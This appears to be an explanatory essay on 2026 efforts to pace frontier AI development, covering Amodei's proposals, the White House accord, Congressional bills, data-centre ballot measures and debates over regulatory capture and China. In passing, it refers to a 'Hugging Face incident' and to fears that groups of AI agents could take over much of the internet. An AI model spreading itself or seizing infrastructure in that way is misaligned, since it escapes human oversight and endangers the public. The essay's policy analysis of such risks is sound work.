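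He thinks there should be limits on what AI companies can do. He believes voters are entitled to decide whether their neighbours may own nuclear weapons, and therefore to stop AI from putting extremely powerful weapons within everyone's reach. He also wants politicians to respond if AI concentrates wealth and power in a few companies.

Masley's distinction works well for the mosque and the weapon because the mosque is harmless and the weapon plainly is not. It is less useful for judging automation at work. If an employer replaces a bookkeeper with an AI system, she may feel the AI company has harmed her, while the employer thinks he has only found a cheaper supplier. Masley wants people with different values to deliberate about automation, but his distinction does not settle whether the bookkeeper or the employer is right. The distinction also leaves towns more freedom to regulate than his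 example suggests. He thinks data centres trouble their neighbours no more than other industries do. Even if he is right, towns regulate other industries, and they can set one noise limit for mosques, foundries and data centres.

Masley also doesn't want majorities to decide what chatbots believe. More Americans view Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, favourably than unfavourably, and Masley is glad that the main AI models don't share that favourable view.

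Companies have found it hard to give outsiders a say voluntarily. Masley quotes an interview in which Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, described Google's attempt to set up an ethics board with nine independent members. The members could not block a technology and would have seen only what the company showed them. People soon campaigned against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her remarks about gay and transgender people. Other members resigned, and the board, which had taken two years to prepare, collapsed within a week. Google's parent company then lost interest in a plan to turn DeepMind into an organisation with a legal duty to consider everyone its work affected. Outsiders invited onto such a board lose their influence when the company changes its mind, which is one reason to prefer a law.

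Poll results on AI depend on the question. Masley reports that for most of the things Americans use AI for, more say it helps than say it hurts, but that they think AI is more likely to make society worse than better. These answers are compatible, just as a commuter can like her own car and hate the traffic. Hashim and colleagues mention a poll for their newsletter, Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. But a slowdown could mean a six-week delay or a ban lasting decades, and someone might want the delay and oppose the ban. The poll is therefore better evidence of a general mood than of support for any particular bill.

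### The calls to slow down

Calls for a slowdown date back to the time of Cowen's post. In March 2023 Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the companies continued. In 2025 more than 50,000 people signed a statement calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

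In 2026, people who build frontier AI joined in. On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, 267 of them anonymous, according to akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. By early August, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison put the number at 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

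The employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development, but they did not ask for a pause. In the letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" but that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to do so. The request is modest enough that someone could sign it while hoping never to use the tools.

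On 4 September, the state legislators who led the drafting of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois went further and called on the companies to slow down together (New York State Assembly, 2026). They thought such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, even though they had just passed what they considered the strongest state laws in the country.

Amodei's first essay followed on 12 September. He had two reasons for writing it. AI was increasingly speeding up AI research, and he feared that within six to twelve months a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

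1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the sort of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where antitrust law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

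Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Hassabis was more guarded and said the details needed work, while Musk wrote, "Dario is right" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*).

Amodei did not support the 2023 letter and still thinks a pause then would have made little sense. The models were too weak to act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable answer about what a delay would teach, but it also means the best time to slow down comes when the models are already dangerous and the companies have the most money to lose.

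On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check the controls, an external auditor, and a board committee to oversee all of it. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. For now the steps are voluntary, and none limits how fast a company may develop AI.

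### A waiting period for new models

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, was about what the law should require. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had proposed that the government test models as it tests aircraft and be able to block their release. By November he also wanted officials to be able to block training and internal use. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using it internally, government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and every frontier company would have to admit outside evaluators.

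The most original proposal is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Suppose a company takes six months to build each model with the help of the last, and can do nothing on the next model during the wait. Each model would then take eight or nine months, and the company would build about three in two years instead of four. If AI sped up research so much that a model took only one month, the wait would extend that to three or four months, and the company would build three or four models a year instead of twelve. The rule slows a company most when AI is improving fastest, which is when Amodei thinks people are most likely to lose control. In practice, a company could keep working with its older models, so the delay would be shorter than in this example.

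A company might also avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, none of which counts as "much more capable". Five successive improvements of 10 per cent compound to 61 per cent. To prevent this, officials would have to compare each model with the last one that had gone through the wait.

Amodei would also let officials stop a company from training or using models beyond certain levels of capability until its safety measures had improved to match. He did not say what the levels should be, so whoever sets them would decide how much AI development is paced.

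Amodei continues to reject a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". These are separate objections, as were the two claims that Cowen conflated in his post. If Amodei's only objection is that a pause is infeasible because China would not join, he should welcome one that China did join. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks him to say whether he would.

### What each bill would let the government decide

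By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had proposed a ban on superintelligence and three major bills to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law.

| Proposal | What the government could decide | Who would test models | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Whether to block a dangerous model | Independent organisations | Democratic bill |
| MONITOR Act | Whether a company may release each advanced model | Independent organisations | Democratic bill |
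| SAFE AI Act | Whether a model is safe enough to release, and how fast capabilities may grow | Government evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | How to enforce a permanent ban that Congress had already chosen | A new federal department | Introduced in September |

Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the first three. It is the only one that deals directly with pacing. Officials could limit the growth in a model's capabilities, or the computing power and other resources used for it, and could require people to supervise AI research, in effect forbidding a company to automate that research completely. This would be steering, whereas the FRONTIER Act is closer to oversight because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act is also a form of oversight, but the power to refuse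 every new model would allow considerable steering.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a ban on superintelligence. They define it partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", according to a summary quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This wording leaves unclear which people an AI must match, and at which tasks. Current models already do better than most people at mathematics and worse at many other things. A court might never apply the ban if it required a system to exceed people at everything, but it might apply the ban to products already on sale if it required only a few tasks.

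The bills changed quickly. The version of the FRONTIER Act that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July was part of a package that would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). None of the three bills now overrides stronger state laws, but Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined Trahan's revised version.

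The SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness is time. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most other measures would start 18 months later. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that they could pass a bill but that the White House might not welcome it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats would need many Republican votes.

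The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois do not limit how fast companies develop AI. Amodei describes them as transparency laws, which make companies disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. Federal officials took their most forceful action of 2026 through export controls, not these laws, and it put Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of use in June. When officials also held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the company split its release into restricted tiers, according to Fortune (2026).

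### Votes on data centres

Many Americans have now voted on data centres, though most have never voted on a frontier model. On 3 November 2026 there were 41 local data centre measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), and voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

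These votes are collective decisions with legal effects. A town can keep out a data center, or threaten to refuse it unless the company pays for a power line or installs quieter cooling. The town has much less influence over AI itself. A company that loses a vote can build in the next county, or in Texas or Norway, and the model it trains there will still reach the town. Voters also cannot choose which kind of AI to refuse, because the same data center might train a frontier model or help a hospital read scans.

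If enough towns refused data centers, computing power would become scarcer and AI would probably develop more slowly. This would be a strange way to set the pace, because it would depend on which towns had spare land and electricity, and a shortage would delay safety research and medicine along with everything else. Many voters may not have wanted to slow AI at all, since someone can vote against a data center for fear of a higher electricity bill and still use chatbots.

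Amodei thinks hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for wider economic fears about AI. If he is right, a company could pay for all the extra electricity, as Anthropic has pledged to do for rate increases, and still lose the vote. Ballots do not record voters' motives, but Masley has more reason to worry about votes driven by these fears than about votes over noise or water, because a town that refuses a building only because it dislikes the users is treating them much as the Catholic town treated the Muslims.

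### Whether the companies would capture their regulator

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to supervise it. Sacks suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI want this, and Townhall's essay develops his case. It cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major airline in 40 years. It also argues that audits are a fixed cost that large companies can bear but small ones can't. A $10 million audit would take 0.1 per cent of a company's revenue if it earned $10 billion a year, but 20 per cent if it earned $50 million.

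Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which removes much of this problem. In November he answered another of Townhall's complaints, that his September essay had ignored liability. He wrote that regulation should come in addition to liability, and that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits.

The airline example is less damaging to the case for AI regulation than it looks. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which routes airlines could fly and what fares they could charge, so it could shut out a competitor whose planes were safe. Congress abolished the board in the 1980s but kept the agency that checks aircraft safety, and new airlines entered the market. An AI regulator would be harder to capture if it could consider only whether a model was dangerous, and not the state of the market.

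Some forms of pacing rule could still protect the leaders. Suppose the best company's models score 100 on some scale and a rival's score 80. If neither may improve by more than 20 per cent a year, they can reach 120 and 96 after one year, and the gap grows from 20 points to 24. If the limit is instead a ceiling of 120 for everyone, the rival can catch up. The SAFE AI Act would let officials limit the rate of growth, so the choice between a growth limit and a ceiling would matter a great deal to Meta or a new company.

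Amodei suggested METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, as an embedded evaluator. Sacks also denies that METR is independent, citing its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A good remedy is for someone other than the companies to choose the evaluator. More than a dozen groups took this view in a September letter to Senate leaders that Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), published. They asked for the government, not AI companies, to set binding standards, with mandatory independent audits.

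Mowshowitz worries more that the audits will be too weak. He thinks a company could easily write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed little. He also says that the outside evaluators working with Anthropic and OpenAI do not have the full access that the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. If he is right, a law requiring companies to admit evaluators would improve on a promise only if it also specified what the evaluators may see.

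### Whether safety would concentrate power

Putting government evaluators inside the companies makes capture less likely but gives the state more power. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety, warned in July 2026 against letting any one body control AI. In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), he argues that AI already tends to concentrate power, because better models need ever larger data centres that few can afford. He fears that people will then cite safety as a reason to leave AI to the government, a cautious company or a benevolent AI. He grants that there were Soviet spies in America in the McCarthy period, and that the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance, but he thinks neither threat justified the loss of liberty.

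Barak disagrees with those who consider the path inevitable. He writes that people, institutions and legislators can choose how to balance efficiency, safety and freedom. He wants checks and balances, and doubts that centralised means can produce a decentralised future.

His objection is strongest against a licence for every model. An official who can block a model's release can also hint that approval would come sooner if the chatbot spoke more favourably of the president. To guard against this, Amodei proposed in June that the government should be able to block a model only for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that worsens the other risks, with protection against political favouritism. Courts could enforce such a limit, though judges tend to defer to officials who cite national security.

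Leaving the law as it is would not avoid the problem, however, because officials settled June's suspensions by private negotiation. A statute that listed the permitted grounds for a suspension, set a deadline and allowed an appeal would give the government less arbitrary power than it used in June. Barak's argument is a good reason to write the bills narrowly and to prefer several independent testers to one.

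### Whether politicians are the right people

Howell (2026) thinks AI leaders should look for solutions within their own companies instead of passing the problem to politicians. Howell makes this case in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank.

Congress has partly earned this distrust. A House committee approved eleven bills from the AI package in the summer, but by mid-September the full House had not voted on any of them. Obernolte, who has a graduate degree in artificial intelligence, called it a "frustratingly slow process". In his June essay, Amodei compared legislators to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

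But legislators don't need to judge models themselves, just as they don't inspect aircraft themselves. They can set an agency's purpose and limits and let it hire people who understand the technology. Howell's advice also doesn't solve a problem with relying on companies' own judgement, which is that the care taken by most companies cannot make up for one that releases a model able to design a virus. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports Amodei's view that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments could be enough to endanger the public.

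Voluntary measures can at least start sooner, so they are a sensible use of the months before a law takes effect. They may also help legislators. If Anthropic finds in 2027 that a waiting period is easy to evade, for example, Congress can write a better one.

### Whether China would catch up

Trump argues for lighter rules because China might catch up, and Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. It is as uncertain here as it was for Cowen whether the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. But a country with a lead can slow down somewhat even if its rival does not.

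If American companies were nine months ahead and China's pace stayed the same, the Americans could delay five times, for six weeks each, and still be ahead. The nine-month figure is only an illustration, and a lead that consists of secrets can disappear suddenly if someone steals them. But Chinese developers partly learn from American models, so slower progress in America might slow them too.

Amodei wants to lengthen the lead so that the companies can use some of it to work on safety. He would stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, cut off China's remote access to data centres elsewhere, and better protect models against theft and distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. These measures may work against his third step, because China's government has less reason to trust America while America is trying to hold it back. The two governments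 are still talking, though, and Amodei's November essay mentions that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### How much the pace changed

By December the calls and bills had produced some delay, though far less than Amodei asked for. OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks before it released the model to a limited group, and in September its largest planned training run was reportedly on hold while it added safeguards, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and was not a response to an incident. The company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than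 100 others to follow, and plans to try a 14-day waiting period, which is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he wants the law to require.

Both companies kept releasing frontier models. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* points out that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, a few weeks before Amodei's second essay.

These delays are weaker evidence of a slowdown than they appear, because a company that postpones training by six weeks can use the time to buy chips and improve its methods, and then train a better model than it would have in November. Measuring the effect would require knowing how capable the models would have been without the delay, which nobody knows. Moving a hundred engineers to safety work may well slow capabilities more than the six-week delay, but that is even harder to measure.

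Cowen's August answer that "not much" could significantly slow AI has therefore held up so far as a forecast. Six weeks is about 6 to 12 per cent of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. But the events of 2026 count against the stronger claim in his column's headline, that nothing can stop AI. Officials took two frontier models off the market for several weeks, and Anthropic announced a delay to its next model in the same month that it first sold shares to the public. Neither needed a world government or China's consent. Both chose to limit their action to weeks, though Amodei has said that Anthropic's delay may last beyond January.
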